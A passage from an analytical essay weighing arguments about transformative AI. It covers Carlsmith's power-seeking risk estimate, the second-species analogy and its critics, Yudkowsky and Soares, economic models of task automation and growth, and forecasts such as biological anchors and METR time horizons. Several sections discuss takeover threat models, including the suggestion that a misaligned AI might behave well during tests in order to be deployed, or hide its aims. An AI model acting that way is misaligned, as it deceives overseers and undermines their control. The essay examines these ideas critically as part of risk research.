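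The number of steps can also affect the answer. People rarely give a claim about the future a probability close to 100%, so adding steps tends to lower the overall probability. Ten steps at 80% each give only 11%. Carlsmith checked for this by rewriting his argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. He admits this is a weak test, because by then he was used to his original numbers.

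A catastrophe could also happen even if some of the steps failed. Someone might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive, or release it by accident. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI and suggests adding a percentage point or two.

*Eli’s review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes a more basic objection, that listing the steps to disaster makes safety look like the default. One could instead list what people must do to make catastrophe extremely unlikely. If safety required five precautions, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeeded would be only 33%. This calculation has the same weaknesses as Carlsmith's but favours the opposite conclusion. However, giving a single overall probability is not obviously better, because it can hide how many separate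 things have to go wrong.

### Objections to the comparison with animals

Human power may owe more to culture than to individual intelligence, as AI Impacts argues. A person without education or help might fare worse in the wild than a chimpanzee. Ngo also thinks people underrate cultural evolution. But AI systems could have a culture too. They already learn from much of what humans have written, and one system could pass on a discovery to thousands of copies without years of schooling. The importance of culture makes it less plausible that a single brilliant machine could outwit the world alone, but it gives little reason to dismiss the risk from a large population of AI systems that learn from one another.

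Among other animals, greater intelligence does not generally bring dominance. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them, and Carlsmith says that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice. A defender of the analogy can reply that intelligence brings great power only once a species can accumulate technology. Elephants never reached that point, while AI would begin with all the technology humans already have. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves humans as the only example of intelligence bringing great power. Nobody can tell from one case whether more intelligence would bring another enormous gain in power or a much smaller one.

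The record of powerful countries gives some reason for optimism. AI Impacts observes that they arguably control weaker countries without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. This is a good reason not to infer extinction from superior power, but it is less reassuring about control, which colonised peoples often lost for generations. Empires also needed their subjects' labour, and the subjects had the same basic mental abilities as their rulers, so they could learn to use the rulers' weapons and methods of organisation. AI that could do all the work would not need people in this way, and people could not catch up with it by studying.

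People design AI, which Carlsmith considers a more important weakness in the analogy than the case of the chimpanzees and mice. The gorillas' ancestors did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas developers choose how to train an AI, test it and decide whether to release it. However, training does not guarantee the intended result. Natural selection favoured humans who had more surviving children, yet humans invented contraception.

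Carlsmith changes the analogy to allow for human control. In his version, scientists create chimpanzees cleverer than humans, keep them in a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and plan winning election campaigns, but they do not care about helping people. During a pandemic, people would face strong pressure to use them. Politicians and companies that refused their help would lose to rivals who accepted it, and each new use could give the chimpanzees more influence.

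Humans in this example have the advantages that gorillas lacked, and could still lose control. But the example assumes that the chimpanzees do not care about people, whereas AI developers would try to build an AI that does. If people can design the new species, we cannot predict the outcome from the analogy without a separate argument that the designers will fail to give it suitable goals.

AI systems might also fail to act together. Commenting on Carlsmith's essay *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, one reader compares them to clever people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else but have no common cause. An AI planning a takeover would have to recruit others, and any of them might reveal the plan. Another reader replies that this assumes many of the systems are reliably on our side. Without such allies, people could lose control even if the AI systems never united.

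Ngo points out in the AXRP interview that copies of one misaligned system would all be misaligned, so having more of them would add little safety. Humans have fought one another throughout history, but gorillas still lost much of their forest. Divisions among AI systems would help people only if some powerful systems protected them, or if people could play the systems off against each other.

### Intelligence and common sense

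David Leslie rejects the idea of intelligence behind Russell's examples. In *Raging robots, hapless humans* (2019), his *Nature* review of *Human Compatible*, he was not convinced that a second intelligent species would ever arrive. He argues that Russell reduces intelligence to choosing effective means to an end, then hedges because this cannot account for everything intelligence involves. He finds it hard to see any intelligence in a machine that gives people tumours to cure cancer. Leslie thinks the real control problem is how to restrain the people who build increasingly autonomous AI on the basis of such a narrow definition.

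His criticism of the definition does not remove the danger, because a machine that could outplan people in pursuit of a foolish goal would still be a problem for them, whether or not they called it intelligent. His concern about the builders is also compatible with Russell's, since careless developers are one reason a dangerous system might come into use.

In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system that includes emotions, desires and a sense of self. She concludes that a machine with general intelligence would develop its goals by taking part in human society, and would have the common sense and values to pursue them reasonably. She also doubts that it could combine human flexibility with a computer's speed and precision. She accepts that she cannot prove this.

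Later progress has given her argument mixed support. AI systems now read long documents in seconds and use ordinary software for exact arithmetic, so flexible language skills and mechanical speed can go together. But they usually understand what a request means without having every exception spelt out, which makes the most literal Midas stories less likely. Still, an AI could understand what people want without caring about it, just as a successful fraudster understands his victims. Carlsmith adds that a misaligned AI with enough understanding could behave well during tests so that people would put it to use.

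### Hanson's charge of prejudice

Robin Hanson thinks much of the concern about AI comes from a general fear of what is different. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Hanson describes people as "othering" AI systems and says that "hate" and "intolerance" are not too strong as words for this attitude. He thinks AI will resemble people more than its critics expect, because developers will design it to fill human jobs, and laws and social incentives will constrain it as they constrain us. He also expects human values to change so much that our descendants could seem just as alien to us.

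Carlsmith agrees that people have often mistaken harmless differences for dangerous ones, but he thinks some differences justify fear. If a man likes to murder people, it is not prejudice to worry about what he would do with more power. Carlsmith also says that the people most worried about AI do not object to it because it is made of silicon, and that they generally accept that a conscious machine's suffering would matter.

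Carlsmith finds Hanson's optimism about AI poorly supported. A system trained to do an accountant's job well need not acquire an accountant's values. Laws might also stop protecting people if AI systems held most of the physical power, since someone has to enforce them. He has more difficulty with Hanson's point about future humans. If their values would drift far from ours even without AI, consistency might require people to control their descendants as well as AI, which makes him uncomfortable. This is a serious challenge to anyone who wants present values to determine the long-run future, though it matters much less to someone who mainly fears that AI will kill people or take their power by force.

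In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Carlsmith argues that people should also feel curiosity and respect towards a new kind of mind. He contrasts a filmmaker who befriended an octopus with Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears until one killed him. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures but misjudged how they would respond. AI might be easier to misjudge because developers train it to seem human. Carlsmith therefore answers the charge of prejudice without claiming that AI must be an enemy or that its interests do not matter.

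### Yudkowsky and Soares

The strongest current statement of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of uncertain steps, while Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI using methods like today's. Their case depends more on how developers train AI than on the fate of animals.

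Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI as grown rather than carefully designed. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well, without understanding what most of the numbers do. They think this will produce preferences that nobody intended. Evolution gave people a liking for sweetness that led them to energy-rich food, and people then invented sweeteners with almost no energy. An AI might likewise satisfy its learnt preferences by doing things that never came up in training. Few of the preferences it could have, they argue, would be best satisfied by leaving people alive and free, so it would use the world's resources for something else. People would lose the resulting conflict, just as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess program without knowing which moves it will play.

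Yudkowsky and Soares also do not expect testing to solve the problem, because developers can safely study an AI only while it is too weak to take over. Its behaviour then might not show what it would do once it was strong enough. If the first AI that could take over were misaligned, developers would have no chance to correct the mistake.

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objects that this reasoning relies on a sharp break between the AI systems people can study and the first one able to defeat them. An explosion in AI's abilities could create such a break, but she finds the book does little to show that one will happen. If AI improves gradually, developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems and apply those lessons to slightly stronger ones.

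A defender could correctly answer that some system would still be the first one able to win, however gradual the progress. But lessons from earlier systems are more likely to apply to that system if it differs only slightly from them. Gradual progress would help less if AI systems hid their aims, or if competition left developers no time to fix the problems they found. Collier's objection is therefore a good reason to reject the claim that disaster is nearly certain, but it does not rule out a risk as large as Carlsmith estimates.

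### What the analogy supports by itself

Even if we are undecided about the goals of AI, the history of humans and other animals shows that one species can gain enormous power over another without intending to harm it. People mostly cleared forests for timber and farmland, and gorillas suffered because they lived there. The weaker side may also be unable to reverse what has happened. It is therefore reasonable to expect anyone who builds AI more capable than people to explain how people would stay in control. Pointing out that humans have always controlled their machines is not enough, because those machines could not plan better than their owners.

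The history does not show how likely a takeover is, when it might happen or whether people would survive it. It also cannot show that a very capable AI would behave like a species. If a system designed medicines better than any chemist but had no aims beyond that task, it would have no reason to compete with people. Its owners might still use it to gain power over everyone else, which is a different danger.

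Russell also compares the arrival of superintelligent AI to that of a superior alien civilisation. The comparison does not assume that either would be hostile. He thinks there would be pandemonium if such a civilisation announced that it would reach Earth in 30 to 50 years, whereas the response to the prospect of superintelligent AI has been underwhelming.

*AGI safety from first principles* uses the comparison with an alien message to argue that how seriously people should take a danger doesn't depend only on how likely it is. Even if people doubted that the message was genuine or that the aliens were hostile, they should put a great deal of effort into preparing. The comparison exaggerates the evidence about AI, since nobody has received an announcement with an arrival date. It also leaves out that people are building AI themselves and can influence what arrives, an advantage that both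 Russell and Carlsmith acknowledge.

Ngo rejects the claim that AI safety should remain a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe were far below 1%, and he warns against using the comparison to support it. He says most researchers in the field think the chance is much higher. If it were that low, their concepts and arguments would probably contain some basic confusion, which they would have to clear up before they could do useful work on making AI safer.

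## Does output follow if machines do most tasks but not all?

The labour-substitution and most-important-century arguments both depend on machines doing nearly all the work, in the economy or in research. If a few tasks still required people, those tasks might hold back everything else, and growth could stay slow even with extremely capable machines. The second-species argument depends less on such broad automation, because an AI that was superhuman at strategy and hacking might seize power even if people still did some jobs, such as driving ambulances.

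In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones argues that bottlenecks slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. Most links in a chain of tasks must improve for the economy to grow, but breaking one can do great harm. For example, someone could use AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Jones is describing misuse, but his point also applies to AI with goals of its own. Bottlenecks would still give people some protection, because an AI that needed humans to run its power stations would have a reason to keep them alive, as Butler expected of his machines.

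### When machines do nine tasks in ten

Suppose ten people make chairs in a workshop. Each chair takes ten steps of equal length, and one person does each step. The owner then buys machines that do nine of the steps instantly and cost nothing to run. If the nine people who did those steps go home, the workshop makes no more chairs than before, because the tenth person still works at the same speed. If all ten people do the remaining step, the workshop makes ten times as many.

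The steps are perfect complements, which means that doing more of one never makes up for doing less of another. Most work allows some substitution. A clinic with very good automatic diagnosis, for instance, might need fewer follow-up appointments. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how much of this is possible, and it is zero for perfect complements. If machines do a share m of all tasks, free and without limit, output rises by a factor of

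(1/(1−m))^(σ/(1−σ)) if people stay in their old jobs or go home

(1/(1−m))^(1/(1−σ)) if people move to the remaining tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive the formula without movement in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, and Erdil and Besiroglu derive the formula with movement. Both formulas hold when σ is below 1. The table assumes that every task costs the same at the start.

| Tasks that machines do | Perfect complements, people stay | Perfect complements, people move | Elasticity 0.5, people stay | Elasticity 0.5, people move |
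|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No rise | 2 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | No rise | 10 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | No rise | 100 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Most of the gain in output comes as the last tasks are automated. If tasks are perfect complements and workers can move freely to the remaining tasks, automating the first half of all tasks only doubles output, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. Someone who had seen only the first half automated could easily conclude that automation does little for growth.

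The table optimistically assumes an unlimited supply of machines. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. The columns with movement also overstate how easily people can change jobs. An accountant cannot become an electrician in a week, and some may never make the change.

Economists disagree about the elasticity. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 between capital and labour in the United States. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 between tasks. In their model, the two can differ because firms also change which tasks they automate when wages change, which makes capital and labour easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. At 0.3, automating 90% of tasks multiplies output by 2.7 if people stay in their old tasks and by 27 if they move to the tasks that machines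 can't do. Whether people can move therefore affects output more than whether the elasticity is 0.3 or 0.5.

It also matters how long the rise takes. A tenfold rise over nine years would mean growth of about 29% a year, close to the usual threshold for explosive growth. Over 40 years it would mean about 6% a year, which is fast for a rich country but has happened in poorer ones.

### The last 1% of research

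In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky says the weakest point in his series is that AI might automate only 99% of what research needs. It might propose experiments without being able to run them, or run them but have to wait for regulators. Even AI that could do everything a scientist does would sometimes have to wait for results. He adds that his dates draw on surveys asking experts when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some of the experts may have imagined less complete automation, or machines that could do the work but that people would not trust with it.

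In the table, automating 99% of tasks is enough for a hundredfold increase even with perfect complements, provided that researchers move to the remaining 1% and that extra people can speed up that work. For example, a hundred technicians can prepare samples faster than one, but they cannot finish a two-year drug trial in a week.

Suppose a medicine takes ten years to develop, including six years of trials. If AI did everything else instantly, each medicine would still take six years. But a company could test many more medicines at once, so the number reaching patients might rise enormously. Delays would slow Karnofsky's feedback loop more, because one round of research often needs the results of the previous one.

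He accepts most of the objection and admits that his series does not explain how each step of research could become fast or automatic. He replies that AI might need to fully automate only the few technologies he had listed, such as computers, solar panels and robots. That could give misaligned AI dangerous resources even if medicine and law changed little. Digital people would require more, because AI would also have to replace experiments on the brain with simulations or learn from real experiments much faster.

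This reply removes some of the slowest obstacles, such as clinical trials, which solar panels don't need. But automation must still be nearly complete within his shorter list, from the mine to the finished chip. Karnofsky acknowledges that he has not shown this in detail, and that his confidence rests partly on many conversations and his judgement of who was making sense. The objection weakens forecasts of explosive growth in the 2030s more than it weakens his main claim, which allows until 2100 for AI to remove the last bottlenecks.

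### Weak links in the American economy

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much bottlenecks, which they call weak links, would slow growth. Software accounts for about 2% of American output. If AI did everything that software does now, with infinite productivity, they calculate that output would rise by about 2% at an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. At 0.3, their formula gives a rise of about 0.9%. They then suppose that AI does half of all paid work, again with infinite productivity. That work accounts for about a third of output, yet at an elasticity of 0.3 the economy would grow by only 18%.

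Those calculations leave everyone else's work unchanged. If the displaced people and their equipment moved to other tasks and were just as productive there, the formula with movement would give a rise of 78% instead of 18%. Spread over ten years, this would add about 6 percentage points to annual growth, which would be a very rapid change but far from explosive. Weak links are therefore a serious problem for anyone who expects explosive growth from AI that can do only office work.

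Jones and Tonetti also estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. When a firm replaces a worker with a machine, the two usually cost about the same, so the firm gains little at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year in every sector studied. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

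To estimate how many tasks machines had taken over, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their estimate of the minimum lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They also warn that the numbers in their draft, from March 2026, may change.

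Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to simulate a future in which automation speeds up research as well as production. If machines keep improving as they have in private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In a faster case, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they put at 0.5% a year. Their examples of work that people may still do for decades include rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

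*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously economists take weak links. Another reply, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), focuses on timing. It describes Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blog's author expects at least 30% by then, believing that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

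The effect of automation on annual growth depends on how quickly it happens. Between 1950 and 2023, the share of tasks left to people fell from an estimated 67% to 19%. With perfect complements and free movement, this would multiply output by 67/19, or about 3.5. Over 73 years that is 1.7% a year, which is close to ordinary growth. If the human share now fell by a factor of ten, to 1.9%, output would rise tenfold. That would mean growth of 3.2% a year if it took another 73 years, and almost 30% a year if it took nine. Economists and AI optimists could therefore agree about weak links and still make very different growth forecasts if they disagree about the speed of automation.

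### Small estimates for the next decade

Jones and Tonetti also report a much smaller estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. In 2024 he calculated that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, so productivity would be less than 1% higher at the end of the decade than without AI.

An estimate of this kind multiplies several fractions. Suppose, as an illustration, that AI can affect 20% of all work, that using it is worthwhile for a quarter of that work, and that it cuts costs there by 15%. The gain is

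0.20 × 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0075

This is a rise of 0.75% over the whole decade. Because the factors multiply, modest disagreements about each can change the total a lot, and doubling all three would raise it eightfold. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times his figure.

Even the higher figure is far from explosive growth. But a calculation like this takes the tasks that AI can do as given, while the labour-substitution argument is about what happens when machines can do almost all tasks. Acemoglu's estimate could be right for the decade after 2024 without being much evidence about the decade in which machines take over the last few tasks.

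### Law, land and demand

Erdil and Besiroglu think it unlikely that regulation, physical inputs or slow automation would block explosive growth. On regulation, they expect AI to resemble nuclear weapons more than nuclear power. Governments have heavily restricted nuclear power, but they have controlled nuclear weapons imperfectly because the weapons offer such a great military advantage, and AI would offer a military advantage too.

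For physical inputs, they start with the historical record. Growth has become roughly 30 times faster since the age of farming, and one major new bottleneck, slow population growth, has appeared in that time. A simple rule for estimating rare events gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up by a further factor of ten. They consider this too pessimistic after looking at particular resources. For example, cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. China's economy has grown by about 10% a year for long periods and by 15% in some years, so 30% growth would be only twice its fastest pace, and AI would help with the building. These comparisons suggest that there would be enough land and equipment overall, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular town would approve a power station quickly.

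Erdil and Besiroglu find slow automation a more compelling objection than most. If robots remained difficult to build, output might rise 10,000-fold over 80 years, which is only about 12% a year. They reply that a delay of 30 to 40 years is about the longest they find plausible, and that growth would be fastest at the end. In the perfect-complements example, if machines take over another 1% of all tasks each year, output grows by 1% in the first year, by 11% in the year after machines reach 90%, and by 100% in the year after they reach 98%. A slow start is therefore weak evidence against a later boom, but only if machines can eventually do the last tasks.

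Misaligned AI could also prevent explosive growth, because people might refuse to let it work unsupervised. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which people keep 25% of tasks and the elasticity is one third. Output would then rise eightfold, and they accept that growth might never become explosive. They still think this is unlikely, because they regard both assumptions as unfavourable. They also warn against treating all these obstacles as independent, because several would matter much more if the elasticity were low. An elasticity of one third no longer looks extreme, since Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

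Samuel Hammond is less convinced that growth could become explosive. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he expects AI to raise growth temporarily, possibly dramatically, but struggles to imagine growth of 30% a year lasting. He objects that the simplest growth models produce steady growth only if returns to investment are exactly constant. If returns diminish even slightly, growth eventually fades, and if they increase slightly, output accelerates towards infinity. Erdil and Besiroglu's model is less sensitive, because better ideas can offset some diminishing returns. But Hammond doubts that research would stay as productive with a vast number of AI researchers.

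He also argues that growth in one business does not necessarily mean growth everywhere. A pizzeria might use its profits to get better at making pizza, but customers would eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and its new ideas might not help make those. This is a good objection to extrapolating from one industry, but it is weaker against AI that can do any job, since the same machines could learn to make hamburgers.

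Hammond's point about demand is harder to answer. Machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington earned an average of $17.47 an hour when he wrote, because people with high incomes were willing to pay for human service. Even the very rich have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they buy. If machines made most goods almost free, people might spend most of their money on human company and attention, and measured growth could slow. But a government or company could still build as many robots and solar panels as possible, so demand is a better argument against a consumer boom than against the industrial expansion Karnofsky describes.

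### Adoption as the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that how quickly AI changes the economy depends more on adoption than on AI's abilities. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of new methods from the design of useful products, the decision to use them, and the wider changes in organisations and laws that let people benefit. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but still consider it important, comparing it to electricity, and they expect its economic effects to take decades.

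Their main historical example is electricity. Its benefits hardly appeared in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Learning how to do this took experiments in many industries.

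Safety slows adoption further. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in the company's internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely let them learn from millions of crashes. Companies also depend on a lot of unwritten knowledge, so an AI may have to learn each workplace separately.

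Narayanan and Kapoor warn against measuring adoption by counting users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. In a follow-up on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that on any given day fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose a model that reasons at length before answering, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered such models. These figures are from 2024 and 2025, when AI could do less, and are a poor guide to current use. They are still a good reason to ask how much work AI does instead of how many people have tried it.

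Radiology fits their account. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology. It has hired 55% more radiologists since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them, a prediction he later withdrew. Radiologists do more than interpret images, so cheaper interpretation can increase demand for the rest of their work. The example is weaker evidence about what would happen if a machine could do the whole job.

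The writer Scott Alexander responded to the essay by emphasising AI that improves itself, which Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed. They answered that self-improvement would not remove obstacles outside the AI, such as regulation, experiments on people and institutions that are slow to change. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. But they conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

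Another reply is that AI able to do any job could plan a factory's new layout and train the staff, which electricity could not do. It could also run new companies, which would have no old habits to change and could undercut existing firms. Adoption might then take far less than 40 years in industries that are easy to enter, but it could remain slow in medicine and aviation, where new companies need the same licences and safety tests as old ones. AI companies can use each new system as soon as it works, so slow adoption elsewhere does little to delay a boom that begins with their own research.

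### Code written and software released

Software developers adopted AI early, so their work is a useful test of whether output rises with automation. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined records of each developer's work with records of which AI tools they used. They used a matched event study, which follows developers before and after they adopt a tool and compares them with similar developers.

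Demirer and colleagues measured coding activity in commits, the saved sets of changes that developers add to a project. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside a developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The effect on finished work was much smaller. They found 50% more projects and only 30% more releases, which are versions of a program made available to users. Quartz reports an even wider gap for the latest tools, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases.

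Developers also released moderately more new apps in the four large app stores that the study examined, but total app use did not increase. According to MIT Sloan, downloads and user reviews did not rise in proportion to the number of new apps. This fits Hammond's point about demand, since people have no more hours in which to use apps than before. Some new software may still be valuable without many users, such as a program that a small company writes for itself.

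Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort. As a simple illustration, suppose coding makes up 57% of the cost of a release and people do everything else. At an elasticity of 0.25, 180% more coding produces about 30% more releases, as in the study. Even unlimited free coding would produce only a third more. But if the developers spent the time they saved on the remaining steps, such as checking and testing, releases would triple.

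The study is good evidence that more code does not automatically mean more useful software, but weaker evidence that the bottleneck will last. Developers may have adopted AI just as they were starting busy projects, and matching them with similar developers cannot rule this out. Commit counts can also overstate the work done if AI agents save their changes more often than people do. Most importantly, the newest tools had been in use for only a short time. Companies may not yet have reorganised around them, and factories that had only just installed electric motors would also have shown disappointing results.

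### What would settle the question

National growth figures cannot settle this question soon. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth is almost the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3% of them. A better test would be an industry where machines had done at least 90% of the work for several years, long enough for companies to reorganise and workers to change jobs.

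Software may be the first industry to provide a test. At an elasticity of 0.25, automating 90% of the work would roughly double output if people stayed in their old roles and raise it more than twentyfold if they moved to the remaining tasks. If the amount of software people pay for and use has only doubled after five years, Jones and Tonetti's view would look much stronger. A twentyfold rise would be strong evidence that bottlenecks ease once people have time to adjust.

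That result would still leave doubts about mines, factories and laboratories, where machines have to handle physical objects. The most informative test of Karnofsky's argument would be a field such as battery research, where scientists have to build and test what they design. If AI did 99% of the work there and confirmed improvements came no faster than before, the weak point he identified would be a serious flaw. If improvements came ten times as fast for several years, the remaining 1% would matter much less than his critics expect.

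## When AI would have to arrive, and what forecasts say

Tests like these could show what near-complete automation does to output, but not when it will arrive. The date matters most to the most-important-century argument, because Karnofsky's claim is false if transformative AI comes after 2100, even if he is right about almost everything else. Cold Takes lists the arrival of such AI this century as one of the series' five basic points.

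The second-species argument does not depend on when advanced AI arrives, though the date affects how urgent it is. If machines could not take control until 2180, people would have about 150 more years to learn how to make AI safe.

The labour-substitution argument depends more on how fast automation happens than on when. Suppose people do 100 kinds of task, and each year firms invent five new ones that need people. If machines take over five a year, human work never runs out, but if they take over 20, it runs out in less than seven years. New tasks also stop preserving human work once machines can learn them as quickly as people can.

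### Cotra's estimate from the human brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra tried to derive a date from the price of computing. Her method, known as "biological anchors", estimates when a company could afford to train an AI by trial and error to do the hardest things people do. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, explains the main version, which works roughly as follows:

1. Estimate how much computing a human brain does. Cotra used Carlsmith's research for this.
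2. Assume that the AI must be ten times as large, in case it uses computing less efficiently than a brain.
3. Estimate how much computing each attempt at a task takes. Labelling a photograph takes a person about a second, but writing a scientific paper can take months. A million attempts at an hour-long task would cost 3,600 times as much as a million attempts at a one-second task.
4. Work out the cost of training. In 2021 it came to about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.
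5. Project how quickly computing will get cheaper, how quickly software will improve, and how much a company could eventually spend. The AI becomes affordable when the budget matches the cost.

Suppose a company could eventually spend $1 trillion. The cost would then have to fall by a factor of a million, or about 20 halvings. If it halved every two years, the date would be about 2061. If the AI could learn from attempts that cost a thousandth as much, ten halvings would be enough, and the date would be about 2041. The date therefore depends heavily on the third step, which reviewers of Cotra's report disputed more than any other.

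The dispute was about whether an AI must practise long tasks from beginning to end. An AI that has learnt to add a good next sentence can write an essay by repeating that step, without training on whole essays. If research also breaks down into short steps, training would take much less computing than Cotra assumed. But computing might not be the main obstacle, because developers also need a way to give an AI a huge number of attempts at research.

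Cotra combined several versions of the calculation. In one very demanding version, she assumed that developers would have to perform as many computations as all the animal brains in history. She also gave 10% weight to the possibility that all the versions underestimated the computation needed. Overall, she estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Karnofsky's figures of 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100 are a little more cautious. He later argued, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that the method is useful, though he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard.

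When Karnofsky wrote, the largest AI models were slightly smaller than a mouse's brain by Cotra's measure. He thought GPT-3 wrote like a person talking without thinking very hard. Five years later, AI systems complete programming tasks that take skilled people many hours, and no developer has spent close to a million trillion dollars on training. This supports the reviewers who thought Cotra's assumptions about long tasks were too pessimistic. It also makes Karnofsky's estimate for 2036 look too low, although transformative AI has not arrived and programming is only part of what research needs.

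### Measuring progress in hours of human work

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to complete tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model is expected to complete half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

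A two-hour horizon does not mean an AI can replace two hours of an employee's day. METR's tasks are self-contained, mostly involve software, and have results that a computer can check. The people METR times know no more about each project than a new hire would, so an experienced employee might finish much faster. AI systems also do considerably worse when people judge the overall quality of their work.

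By 2026 the models had become too good for the test to measure reliably. METR's January update (METR, 2026) had 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more, too few to show how far apart the best models were. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from the AI company Anthropic, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results for 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. He found that 30-minute tasks are only slightly harder for AI systems than two-minute ones. Increasing a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the early growth in time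 horizons probably overstated the improvement in AI, but the uneven scale does not explain the later growth.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

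That weakness matters because researchers have to decide which problems are worth working on. Developers can train an AI on millions of programming problems by checking automatically whether the code works. They have no similar check for a new research direction, which may take years to prove useful.

Records of ordinary work also suggest slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend predicts. Such tasks are more relevant to automating research than tidy test problems are. But four months is a short period, and people may give AI harder work as it improves.

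Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one score. Among the models in Epoch's data, those trained with ten times as much computing score about 15 points higher. The index can compare models that no single test could separate, but it cannot measure abilities its tests don't cover.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures about their own use of AI, several of which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects. Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors wrote the paper in September 2026. All of these figures are self-reported:

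- Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive.
- The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
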